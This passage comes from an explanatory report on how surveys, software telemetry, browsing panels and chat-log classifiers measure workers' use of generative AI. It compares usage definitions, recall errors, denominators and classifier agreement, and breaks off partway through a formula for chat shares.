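Time saved is an effect of using the tool, and it can change while use stays the same. If two analysts each spend an hour with a chatbot, one may get a table that would have taken all afternoon, while the other may spend the hour correcting mistakes. In November 2024, 11.5% of people who had used generative AI on a single day of the week said it had saved them four hours or more, though hardly any of them had used it for that long. Questions about time saved are also harder to answer than questions about use, because respondents must estimate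 how long their work would have taken without the tool. They might not have done some of the work at all without it, in which case it saved no hours on that work.

### Ten tasks for each occupation

In August 2025 the economists added questions about tasks. Workers type in their occupation, and the survey suggests matches from more than 40,000 job titles. About 40% of workers pick one of these matches. The others choose from a short list produced by a program that codes occupations, and about 4% of all workers find nothing suitable and drop out of the sample.

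Workers then see a list of ten detailed work activities and tick those they perform and those that generative AI regularly helps with. O*NET rates the importance of tasks but not of these activities, so Bick and colleagues give each activity the score of the task it belongs to, or the average score if it belongs to several. Because the survey records each person's occupation and includes people who don't use AI, it can provide adoption rates for tasks, which chat logs alone cannot.

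The results for nearly 14,000 workers show that generative AI use is common across occupations but less common for individual tasks. More than 20% of workers use it in four out of five occupations, and more than 70% do in about one in six. Adoption is above 20% for two in five tasks and above half for fewer than 3%, and no task exceeds 70%. Nobody reported using it for some tasks, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

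The share of workers in an occupation who use generative AI can be higher than the share who use it for any single task, because different workers use it for different tasks. If 30% of workers use it for each of five tasks, the share who use it for at least one could range from 30%, if the same workers use it for all five, to 100%, if the five groups overlap little enough.

The type of task only weakly predicts whether a worker uses generative AI for it. Across about 55,600 worker-task pairs, the task accounts for 11% of the variation in whether the worker uses generative AI. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%, but adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. So some people use generative AI for many of their tasks, while others doing the same tasks use it for few or none.

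The economists think that experience explains part of this difference. Users who had started at least six months earlier reported 0.4 more AI-assisted tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they perform. Two features of the survey also push the 44% up. Workers who say they do not use generative AI for their job count as zero on every task, so much of the figure may come from the difference between users and non-users. Some respondents may also tick boxes more freely than others, which would look like a real difference in use.

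The answers are fairly stable. Tasks' adoption rates in different rounds have a correlation of 0.73 to 0.76, which could not happen if people ticked boxes at random. But the list of ten probably makes breadth look smaller than it is in every round, and stable answers would not reveal that. In 2024 the survey offered users a general list of tasks, and 39.5% ranked writing communications among the two that generative AI helped with most. A nurse's ten most important activities may not include writing emails, so a nurse who uses a chatbot only for that would have no box to tick. The word "regularly" also lowers measured breadth because it leaves out occasional help.

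### What people misremember

Even with well-chosen questions, the answers depend on what respondents remember about the previous week. The table shows how five errors would likely affect three of the survey's figures.

| Error | Share who used it last week | Hours assisted | Tasks per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting brief use | Too low | Slightly too low | Too low |
| Misdating use | Too high or too low | Little change | Little change |
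| Rounding time | No change | Too high or too low | No change |
| Guessing from a typical day | Too high or too low | Probably too high | Occasional tasks missing |
| Not recognising built-in AI | Too low | Too low | Too low |

Forgetting mostly affects people who rarely use generative AI. Someone who asked a chatbot one question on Tuesday may report the following Monday that they did not use it at all. The survey then misses a user, but its total hours fall by only a minute or two.

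Misdating also affects the measured share of weekly users more than the share of hours assisted. In November 2024, 7.7% of workers said they had used generative AI on exactly one day in the previous week. If a third of them were remembering use from the week before that, the true share of weekly users would be 2.6 points lower, but the share of hours assisted would be less than 0.1 points lower. Other people make the opposite mistake and date the previous week's use too early, which offsets some of the overcount.

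Errors about time can distort estimates of hours assisted far more, because moving up one band multiplies the estimate. Suppose a consultant spent three hours with a chatbot on Tuesday and ten minutes on each of the other four days. The average is 44 minutes a day, so the correct band is 15 minutes to an hour, which gives an estimate of 7.8% of the working week, close to the true figure of 9.2%. If the consultant remembers Tuesday as a typical day and ticks one to four hours, the estimate jumps to 31.3%. A daily user who rounds 50 minutes up to "about an hour" could choose the same band.

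Some people will underestimate their time, for instance by remembering a quiet day. But long sessions are easier to remember than short ones, and the midpoint method already tends to overstate time. As a measure of the time people knowingly spend with these tools, 6.3% of hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The share of workers who use generative AI for their job, 45.2%, is more reliable because respondents don't have to remember dates or minutes.

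A diary would reduce most of these errors. Respondents who write down what they did on a single day, hour by hour, have less time to forget it and don't need to average over a week. Researchers can't learn much from one day about how often a particular person uses generative AI, but they can estimate the average for a large group if they spread the diary days evenly over the week. Respondents may leave out very short uses and write only "answered emails", for example, unless the diary asks about them.

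Prompting workers during the day relies even less on their memory. A phone could ask them at random moments whether they are using generative AI right now, and the share of yes answers would estimate the share of work hours assisted, without any bands or midpoints. With five prompts a day for five days, a worker whose use matched the national figure of 6.3% would say yes once or twice. That is too few to measure one person's use, but answers from a thousand people would be enough to measure their average. Workers may ignore prompts when they are busy, which would distort the result if they use AI more or less than usual at those times.

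Neither method helps with built-in AI that people do not notice, and counting that use requires a record from the software.

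## What do usage logs record, and whose use do they miss?

Usage logs do not depend on memory, so they can record a ten-second request that the worker later forgot, and its exact time. But each log covers only one product, device or account, and whoever keeps it must choose rules for counting users from its entries.

### Four kinds of log

Companies that make AI tools collect usage data from the program on the worker's computer, which reports what the worker does in it, and from their own servers, which record the requests that reach them. Reports from the worker's computer hold more detail, but some never arrive. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now include more of your active users* (2026) explains that network conditions and software settings had kept some paying users out of the company's reports. In June 2026, GitHub began adding people whom only its servers had recorded. In its example,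 a customer's count of daily users rises from 1,000 to 1,050, but the report can't show which features the extra 50 people used.

Employers usually see a summary of this telemetry on an administration dashboard. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a file that the workspace's owners and administrators can download. It has one row per person, with their name, department, number of messages, the models they used and their first and last active days in the period, but no message text. GitHub gives employers separate counts of each person's sessions, requests, prompts and tokens (GitHub, 2026).

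A browser or network record shows which websites a device visited, when and for how long. Employers can collect these records on work computers, and research companies collect them from volunteers.

Users can also download their history from some tools and give it to researchers. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated theirs for $10 each. Each row of the data held a conversation title and identifier, a timestamp, the student's text and the model's reply. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

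| Log | One record | Who can see it | What researchers must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool maker's telemetry | An account, a time and an action, sometimes with text | The tool maker and researchers it works with | The user's occupation, the purpose, any use of other tools |
| Employer's dashboard | One person's totals for a period | Administrators and people they authorise | What the work was and how long it took |
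| Browser or network record | A device, a web address, a time and a duration | The employer or research company | Whether the person typed anything, and why |
| Exported history | The text and time of each message | The user and anyone they give it to | Whether a chat was for work, and the time spent on it |

Exported histories give the most detail about each person, but the people who donate them are unusual. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an earlier study and received histories from 425. The earlier study had accepted only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which excluded about a third of the people it screened. These histories can show what regular users do, but not what share of workers use ChatGPT.

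### From an event to a percentage

Published figures include an event, such as a click or a prompt, only if it meets the tool maker's definition of use. Microsoft's 365 Copilot report counts someone as active if they submit a prompt in Word's chat pane or ask Outlook to summarise an email thread, but not if they only open the pane. Reading can also count, as when a worker opens the recap of a Teams meeting and looks at the AI-written notes.

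To measure time, researchers group events into sessions, which end after a set period without activity. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, used a 15-minute cut-off to measure how long workers spent on email. A session began when someone opened an email and ended when they left the reading pane and opened nothing else for 15 minutes. If they kept an email on the screen, the session ended 15 minutes after they opened it.

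Suppose a worker sends a chatbot five prompts, at 9:00, 9:05, 9:12, 9:40 and 9:50. If a gap of more than 15 minutes ends a session, there are two sessions, of 12 and 10 minutes, or 22 minutes in total. If the cut-off is 30 minutes, there is one session of 50 minutes. Adding 15 minutes after the last prompt of each of the two shorter sessions gives a total of 52 minutes. The log records only when the prompts were sent, so no rule can determine whether the worker spent the 28-minute gap reading the chatbot's answer or talking to a colleague.

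The companies then count users, but define them differently. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) describes a stricter scheme that Microsoft publishes alongside its basic count. OpenAI also defines groups of heavier users, as does Google in *Review Gemini usage in your organization*.

| Product | Active user | Heavier user | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | One intentional action in the chosen period | "Habitual": used it in at least 9 of the last 12 weeks | People with a Copilot licence |
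| ChatGPT Enterprise | One message in a week from Sunday to Saturday | "Power user": top 20% by messages, and active in at least three tools | People who have ever sent a message |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | One active use in the last 7, 28 or 90 days | "High": top 10% of users, with at least 20 uses in 28 days | People whose licence includes Gemini |

Google's "high" group can never exceed 10% of users, and OpenAI's power users can never exceed 20% of the people with access. If everyone at a company doubled their use, neither share would necessarily rise. Microsoft's "habitual" group has no ceiling, so it is better for tracking change.

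The measured rate of use depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a user and on the denominator. An invented company, for example, has 1,000 staff, buys 400 licences and assigns 320 of them. Of the 320 people with access, 240 have used the tool at some point, 200 used it in the last 28 days, 120 used it last week, and only 60 used it in at least nine of the last 12 weeks.

| Users counted | Of 240 who have ever used it | Of 320 with access | Of 400 licences bought | Of 1,000 staff |
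|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in the last 28 days | 83% | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| 120 last week | 50% | 38% | 30% | 12% |
| 60 in at least nine of 12 weeks | 25% | 19% | 15% | 6% |

Microsoft's active users rate divides active users over 28 days by people with a licence, which would give 63%. OpenAI compares customers by dividing weekly active users by everyone who has ever sent a message, which would give 50%. Chatterji and colleagues divide weekly active users by all employees, which would give 12%. If the company took back the 80 licences that nobody had ever used, Microsoft's rate would eventually rise from 63% to 83% without anyone using the tool more.

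The rate also leaves out people who use Copilot Chat without a Copilot licence. Microsoft counts them in a separate report, which it describes in *New usage intensity and host apps metrics available in Copilot Chat*. If 100 of the company's unlicensed staff used Copilot Chat in the last 28 days, 30% of all staff would be users rather than 20%, but the rate for licensed staff would stay at 63%.

Trends in these reports can reflect changes in who counts as an active user. In July 2025 Microsoft began counting use of web-based Copilot Chat inside Outlook and Teams. Since December 2025 it has also counted people who view documents that an AI note-taker generated in a Teams meeting. An employer whose active users rose in either month would need to check how many qualified only under the new rule.

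Two columns of the same report can count use differently. Microsoft's count of active days includes only days when a person submitted prompts to Copilot Chat. A worker who has Outlook summarise emails every morning but never opens the chat could therefore be listed as an active user with no active days.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

The largest field experiment on an office AI tool shows how much two figures from the same log can differ. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Dillon and colleagues studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half of the workers, chosen at random, received a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and the rest kept their existing software. The researchers followed each firm for up to 24 weeks after it issued the licences. Microsoft's telemetry recorded whether each worker used Copilot each week and in which application. It also recorded time spent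 on email, in Teams meetings and in Word, but not the content of any work.

Over 90% of licensed workers used Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks, and just 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. An employer could therefore accurately report use above 90% or below 40%, depending on whether it counted everyone who had ever used the tool or only those who used it in a recent week.

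An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), gives different figures. It covered 56 firms and just over 6,000 workers, and put average weekly use at 38%, ranging from 9% to 75% across firms. Adding the ten further firms widened the range to between 6.3% and 75%.

That spread between firms is hard to explain from the logs. The worker's firm accounted for 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for the industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect differences in training and management that they could not observe. Another possible reason is that some workers used rival tools. ChatGPT was already publicly available, and a worker who preferred it looked the same in the telemetry as one who used no AI at all.

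The researchers had the same problem when they measured meetings. Many workers at ten of the firms had almost no recorded activity in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. The firms explained that they mostly held video meetings in other products, so the researchers excluded those firms from the meeting results. Without that explanation, these workers would have appeared to hold almost no meetings.

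The experiment's usage rates are more than two years old, from a time when Copilot was new and each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Chatterji and colleagues have ChatGPT Enterprise records up to March 2026. Output tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025. Much of the growth therefore came from existing customers, although tokens can rise because outputs get longer as well as because more people use the product.

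Monitoring software on work computers suggests lower use. In an analysis cited by Young, ActivTrak, which sells such software, found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. The RPS figure for the average user was about 14%. If both figures were true of the same people, the other 43% would have to average nearly a third of their hours with AI. But the two groups differ, and time spent in AI tools may not include AI features built into other software, so the comparison does not prove that survey respondents exaggerate.

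### Work computers, phones and personal accounts

A browsing panel can cover many rival tools at once, but only on the devices its members register. For the Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. The records covered about 2.5 million page visits and gave a person identifier, the device, the web address, the time and the duration for each. Only 13% of the adults visited a generative AI tool's website that month. In a Pew survey the previous August, one third of US adults said they had ever used a chatbot.

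Part of that gap comes from the reference period, since some people who had tried a chatbot once would not have used one in March. Incomplete coverage explains at least part of the rest. Panel members had to install tracking software on personal devices, so the records may lack browsing on work computers, and they contain nothing from mobile apps. An accountant who used ChatGPT only on an office laptop and in its phone app could appear as a non-user. If half of the people who used AI tools that month did so only in apps or on untracked devices, the true share would be 26%, not 13%.

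Researchers also miss visits to chatbots that are not on their list of websites. Pew Research Center counted only visits to named addresses belonging to seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. To avoid inflating the number of page views, it removed visits of zero seconds and merged repeat visits to the same page within one second.

An employer's own logs have the opposite gap, because they cover the tools it provides and miss personal accounts. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults, drawn from a random sample of addresses. The survey asked employed people who had used AI in the past week whether they used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Among those whose employer paid for a subscription, 76% did, as did 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free versions. Many people evidently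 use personal accounts for work, although these percentages do not measure how much.

An employer's logs could miss many of the workers who use AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, which covers advanced and emerging economies, reports that 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools their employer provides. If both figures are shares of the employees who use AI at work, even a complete log of every employer-provided tool would miss about 58% of those users. Some workers hide their use on purpose, but the employer's records also leave out personal accounts that managers know about.

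A widely repeated claim makes personal use look nearly universal. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found regular use of personal AI tools among "workers from over 90% of the companies we surveyed". Only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Lichtenberg's Fortune article on the report, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (2025), kept the word "companies" in its headline. Allwork.Space's version of the story, *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025), changed it to "workers", although the figure is a share of companies.

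The difference is large because a company counts if even one worker uses the tools. Suppose that only 5% of workers use personal AI tools, spread at random across companies of 50 people. The chance that a company has no such worker is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%, so about 92% of the companies would have at least one.

The sample is weak evidence about companies too. MIT NANDA interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. It reports that almost every person used a large language model for work, whereas surveys of US workers put the share below half. The respondents were probably much keener on AI than most employees. The report supports the view that workers use personal tools at many companies that have no official subscription, but it doesn't estimate the share of workers who do.

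### Entries that do not mean someone chose to use AI at work

Some AI features run without a request. GitHub Copilot, for example, can review code changes automatically if an employer sets it to. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) describes reports that separate active users, who ask for a review or apply one of its suggestions, from passive users, whose code Copilot reviewed automatically. If a company turns on automatic review for 100 programmers and 30 of them engage with it, the feature has 30 users or 100, depending on whether passive users count.

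In the Pew records, 58% of the adults made at least one web search during the month that returned an AI-generated summary, more than four times the share who visited an AI tool. People who saw a summary may not have read it or wanted it, so counting them as users would measure how widely Google had deployed the feature.

Other entries come from programs, which can send requests directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). A script that sorts invoices overnight may create thousands of records without anyone present. Chatterji and colleagues leave API use out of their data. OpenAI warns that its compliance records, which employers use for legal and security checks, can also include internal system messages that its dashboard leaves out. Microsoft likewise advises against calculating usage from its audit log.

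Logs count accounts, and an account is not always one person. Two receptionists who share a login appear as one unusually heavy user, while a consultant with a separate account at each of two clients appears as two lighter users. Shared logins therefore make the user count too low and the average use per user too high, and multiple accounts have the opposite effect.

Workers sometimes use their employer's tools for private purposes. *AI in the Enterprise* estimates, from the content of conversations, that 82% to 89% of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use is for work and about 10% is personal. It cites a figure of 27% for the work share of ChatGPT use. Counting every chat as work would therefore overstate work use slightly for Copilot but almost fourfold for ChatGPT.

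## How are logged conversations sorted into work and into tasks?

The work shares of 27% for ChatGPT and 82% to 89% for Copilot Chat come from chat classifiers, the language models that sort logged conversations. Researchers also use these classifiers to calculate a task's chat share, the percentage of logged chats assigned to it. This share depends on which chats the researchers sample, how they define the categories, and whether they count messages, conversations or users.

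### From a private chat to a label

Researchers first draw a sample. For OpenAI's study of consumer accounts, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly selected messages from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample contained nearly a million messages, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). It excluded messages from people who were logged out, were under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, according to The Decoder.

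The mix of work and personal use in a sample also depends on its dates. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a series of reports on Claude use called the Economic Index. Each early edition used seven days of chats, but in 2026 Anthropic began sampling every day. Across its chatbot and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A sample from a single Saturday would therefore overstate personal use. One week it sampled in 2025 was in early August, when schools in many countries are on holiday, so that sample probably missed a lot of homework.

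The next step is to protect users' privacy. For *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft kept the Copilot chats in an "eyes-off" environment, where software could process the text but no person could read it, and only totals left. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella collected the donated histories with a script that deleted names and email addresses in each participant's browser before the upload. They warn that no automatic method reliably removes every identifying detail, such as a description of someone's workplace.

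The classifier then receives a written instruction that defines the categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints the wording for work. The classifier must answer 1 if a message is "likely part of work", such as "rewrite this HR complaint", and 0 if it is not, such as "does ice reduce pimples?" OpenAI gave the classifier no information about the user's occupation. A dermatologist who asked about ice while writing a leaflet for patients would probably count as a non-work user, unless an earlier message had mentioned the leaflet.

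Many messages make no sense without the earlier ones. "Give me 10 more" could be a request for advertising slogans or for baby names. David Deming, who co-authored both the OpenAI study and the RPS, explains in the newsletter forklightning that the team labelled single messages but gave the model the ten messages before each one. Microsoft picked one prompt at random from each Copilot conversation and gave the model three others.

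### How well the labels match people's judgement

To check a classifier, researchers ask people to label some chats by hand and compare the results. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 chats as work and give the same label to 90 of the 100. Marking their 10 chats at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

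| Label | Chats checked | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal (donated histories) | 194 | Person and model | 0.82 |
| Asking, doing or expressing (donated histories) | 194 | Person and model | 0.55 |
| O*NET work activities (*Working with AI*) | 195 | Two people | 0.51 |
| O*NET work activities (*Working with AI*) | 195 | Person and model | 0.40 |
| Topic (OpenAI's consumer study) | 149 | Two people | 0.46 |
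| Quality of the interaction (OpenAI's consumer study) | 149 | Two people | 0.13 |

Like people, models are evidently better at recognising the purpose of a chat than at choosing among hundreds of work activities. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues attribute their moderate kappas to unclear boundaries between O*NET activities. Because of these boundaries, a chat often has no single right answer, and a better model would not change that.

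Labels that are unreliable for single chats can still be useful when averaged over many chats, if the mistakes are random. Tomlinson and colleagues also had a model judge whether the AI had completed the user's task. In one test of that classifier, two people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.25. Yet the activities with high completion rates tended to be the ones users rated with a thumbs up, with a correlation above 0.75.

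The check on the donated histories, however, found a bias towards work. One author labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels, and the model matched 88% of them. In 15 of the roughly 23 mismatches, the model had labelled a personal conversation as work, often because the user wrote in a professional style. Even if all the other mismatches were errors in the opposite direction, the model overstated the work share by at least three percentage points in this sample.

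The error is larger for "expressing", the label for chats in which people share feelings or thoughts. The model found 78% of the conversations that the author had labelled as expressing, but it was right about only 35% of the conversations it gave that label. If those rates hold for the full collection, a reported share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their figures for expressing as upper bounds.

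OpenAI's own check has a different weakness, which is that it used chats from people who tend to be more technical than most. Its staff could not read users' private messages, so the researchers tested their classification instructions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. The blog Thoughtful Technologist, which gives the kappas for the study, also objects that 149 conversations are very few for validating labels on far more messages. That sample is large enough to reveal a classifier that fails badly, but not to estimate its errors for a task that appears in one chat in a hundred.

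### Which chats count as work

The three companies define work differently. OpenAI asks whether a message seems related to "doing some work/employment". A Microsoft study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), tells the model to consider a user's conversations as a whole. Its definition of work also includes job searches, unpaid projects that could improve someone's earning power, and the work of PhD students. An unemployed person who builds a personal website with a chatbot is therefore doing work by Microsoft's definition, but probably not by OpenAI's. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework, so a student's essay counts as neither work nor personal use.

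Some messages would be hard to place under any definition. *When Less Is More* (2026) has a middle category for messages only weakly related to work. It reprints a message from someone who feels they now understand traditional Chinese medicine better and has ideas for promoting its products. The writer could be a sales manager thinking through their work or someone interested in the subject as a hobby.

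What the AI produced only sometimes shows whether a conversation was for work. In Anthropic's data, 80% of conversations that produced marketing content were for work, and more than 80% of those that produced recipes were personal. But conversations that produced plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal, and those that produced translations were split almost evenly.

OpenAI's consumer study found that about half of messages were for work in June 2024 and 27% a year later. According to Deming, work messages grew 3.4-fold over the year, while non-work messages grew eightfold. Starting from an even split, those growth rates would bring the work share down to 30%. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from people who already had accounts, so newcomers with different interests were not the main cause.

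Newer figures come from OpenAI Signals, a dataset that the company updates regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests in this data.

The work shares of 27% in 2025 and 32.2% in 2026 come from two series that are not comparable, so they do not show a recovery. The series also differ on topics, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that information-seeking rose less in Signals than in earlier data. Both series show a large fall in the work share since mid-2024. Signals excludes employer accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so part of the fall in Signals may come from workers who switched to one of these.

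### What people ask the AI to do

In a chat about a sales report, a user might want facts, a finished draft or criticism of a draft. OpenAI uses three labels to sort messages by purpose. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request that the model produce something, and "expressing" messages do neither. Asking and doing were about equal in mid-2024, but by July 2025 asking had reached 52% of messages and doing had declined. Doing is more common at work, where writing and editing requests alone made up about 35% of messages.

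Anthropic instead classifies whole conversations by how the user and Claude divided the task. It groups five types of interaction into automation and augmentation. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works through several versions with Claude. Anthropic (2026) classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation and 52% as augmentation in November 2025.

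The same chat can count as doing in OpenAI's scheme but not as automation in Anthropic's. For example, a lawyer might ask for a draft contract and then send five messages asking for changes. OpenAI would count six cases of doing, because each message requests output. Anthropic would count one conversation as augmentation, because the user repeatedly revised the work with Claude.

The two schemes also gave different trends in 2025. While the share of "doing" messages fell on ChatGPT, the share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Deming notes that the two schemes' instructions differ and that Anthropic classified only messages that could be matched to job tasks. People delegate more at work, so leaving out the growing number of personal chats would hide a shift towards asking.

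Microsoft separates the user's goal from what the AI does to help. If a plumber asks a chatbot why a boiler keeps losing pressure, the user's goal is to diagnose faulty equipment, but the AI is explaining technical information. Tomlinson and colleagues found that in 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common. A ranking of what these plumbers use AI for could therefore show mostly diagnosing faults or mostly explaining, depending on whether it counts the users' goals or the AI's actions.

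Their classifier first summarises the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O*NET activity, and ranks the 332 intermediate activities by how close they are in meaning to these summaries. It then checks the activities for matches in batches of 20. The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. To avoid counting long conversations several times, the researchers divide each one equally among its activities, so a conversation with four activities adds a quarter to each.

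OpenAI assigns each message to one of the same 332 activities, while Microsoft accepts every activity that fits a conversation. Anthropic uses O*NET's job-specific tasks instead. Published summaries can omit such differences. For example, a table in *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes both Microsoft and OpenAI as matching each conversation to its best-fitting activity.

Matching a conversation to a task from a particular job does not prove that the user has that job. Tasks from education and library jobs were the second largest group in November 2025, at 15% of Claude.ai conversations. Much of this was help with coursework, which means that many of the people doing tasks classified as teachers' work were students.

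The companies released more detail in 2026. In January, Anthropic added measures of how complex a task was, what skills it needed, whether Claude succeeded and how much autonomy it had. Later in the year it began labelling the main output of each conversation, using more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. The 2025 study had grouped these activities under broader headings.

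### Messages, conversations and users

The choice of unit can change a result even when every label is correct. Suppose someone sends ten messages in one conversation, the first six to revise a proposal for a client and the last four to plan a holiday.

| What is counted | Work share |
|---|---|
| Each message | 60% |
| The whole conversation, by its main purpose | 100% |
| Each topic within the conversation | 50% |

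Deming says that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between subjects, which is partly why OpenAI labels individual messages. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the third method. It splits more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 US users of ChatGPT and Gemini wherever the wording suggested a new topic, producing about 395,000 "subchats" of roughly three prompts each.

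Very active users create a second difference. Suppose one programmer sends 91 messages about code, and nine other people each send one message asking for help with an email. Coding makes up 91% of the messages, but only 10% of the users do it. Coding's share of conversations depends on how the programmer groups the messages. If they are all in one conversation, coding is one of ten conversations, or 10%. If each message starts a new conversation, coding is 91 of 100, or 91%.

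Real use is similarly uneven, though less extreme. In the donated histories, the median user had 60 conversations, but the average was 162. A group of 530 long-term users, 42% of the participants, supplied 78% of the conversations, so a percentage of all chats in these histories mostly reflects how that group used AI.

One reason to be careful when comparing companies' figures is that they count different units. Programming made up 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's consumer study, while computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations. Claude probably attracts more programmers, but one figure counts messages and the other conversations, and OpenAI's total includes all the personal chats. Neither figure is the share of users who write code with AI, which a survey of workers would measure.

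### The work filter and the AI Observatory

Researchers who study jobs often remove non-work chats before calculating the share of each task. The AI Observatory, an independent project by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, has tested how much data this step can remove. The researchers combined seven existing datasets of chats that users had agreed to share. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the collection contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. When the researchers applied Anthropic's method to this data in 2026, they excluded 48% of the traffic as non-work.

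Filtering out 48% of traffic nearly doubles the share of every task that remains. If coding were 20% of all traffic and all of it were for work, it would be 38% after the filter. Reading that 38% as a share of everything people do with AI would greatly overstate how much of it is coding. The 48% applies to the Observatory's mixture of datasets and models, so Anthropic may remove more or less from Claude's own traffic.

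Filtering out non-work chats still makes sense in a study of work. O*NET contains only the tasks of paid jobs, so a classifier that has to match every chat to one of them may label a question about cooking a family dinner as restaurant work. If personal use grows faster than work use, as it did on ChatGPT, work tasks would also fall as a share of unfiltered chats even while people were doing more of them. Filtering misleads mainly when a report omits how much was removed. Anthropic's reports since January 2026 partly fix this by giving the split between work, coursework and personal use.

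Whether to filter out non-work conversations depends on the research question. Tomlinson and colleagues used chats from a free consumer chatbot and looked for work activities whether or not the user was at work. That suits their aim of estimating which occupations AI could help with, but their results do not show how much people in those occupations use it.

### What outsiders can check

Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, objects that companies publish only the data they choose and that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella similarly complain that OpenAI and Anthropic release summary statistics that nobody outside the companies can re-analyse. An outsider cannot draw a new sample, try a different definition of work or look at the chats behind a surprising number. The companies also have a commercial interest in how useful their products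 appear.

Outsiders can test the method, however, when a company publishes its instructions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained the kappa of 0.82 for work, coursework and personal use by running Anthropic's instruction with an OpenAI model on donated chats that neither company had selected. This is evidence that the labels mean what they appear to mean, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's sample was fair or its totals correct. The donated chats also have their own biases, since the participants were people who do paid tasks online.

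Balayn and colleagues offer a three-part framework for seeing what a company's report leaves out. The first part lists seven kinds of question about AI use, including who uses it, where, when, why and for what. The second covers the method behind each answer, and the third covers which systems, users and settings the researchers studied and whether these support the conclusion. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 industry documents, ranging from research papers to marketing, and found that many described their methods too vaguely and drew conclusions broader than their data allowed.

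Chat classifiers mostly identify what people use AI for. Anthropic's hourly data now also shows when they use it, but a transcript rarely reveals where the user works or who, if anyone, used the result. The third part of the framework is the most useful for interpreting shares of chat conversations. Under it, the claim "a third of AI use is coding" would need to be restated as "a third of sampled Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 matched computer and mathematical tasks".

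## Do surveys and chat logs agree on which tasks AI is used for?

Surveys and chat logs agree only loosely. Bick and colleagues compared the tasks that workers reported in the RPS with those that classifiers identified in chat logs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. For each source, they calculated how AI use divides among O*NET's 332 intermediate activities. The ten largest activities make up 22% of the uses that workers reported, but between 46% and 61% of the chats, depending on the log. Part of this gap would exist even if every worker answered correctly and every chat had the right label, because the survey shares are based on reported uses and the log shares on chats.

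### What a chat share measures

Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as the product of three quantities:

*C*ₜ = *ω*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *n*ₜ

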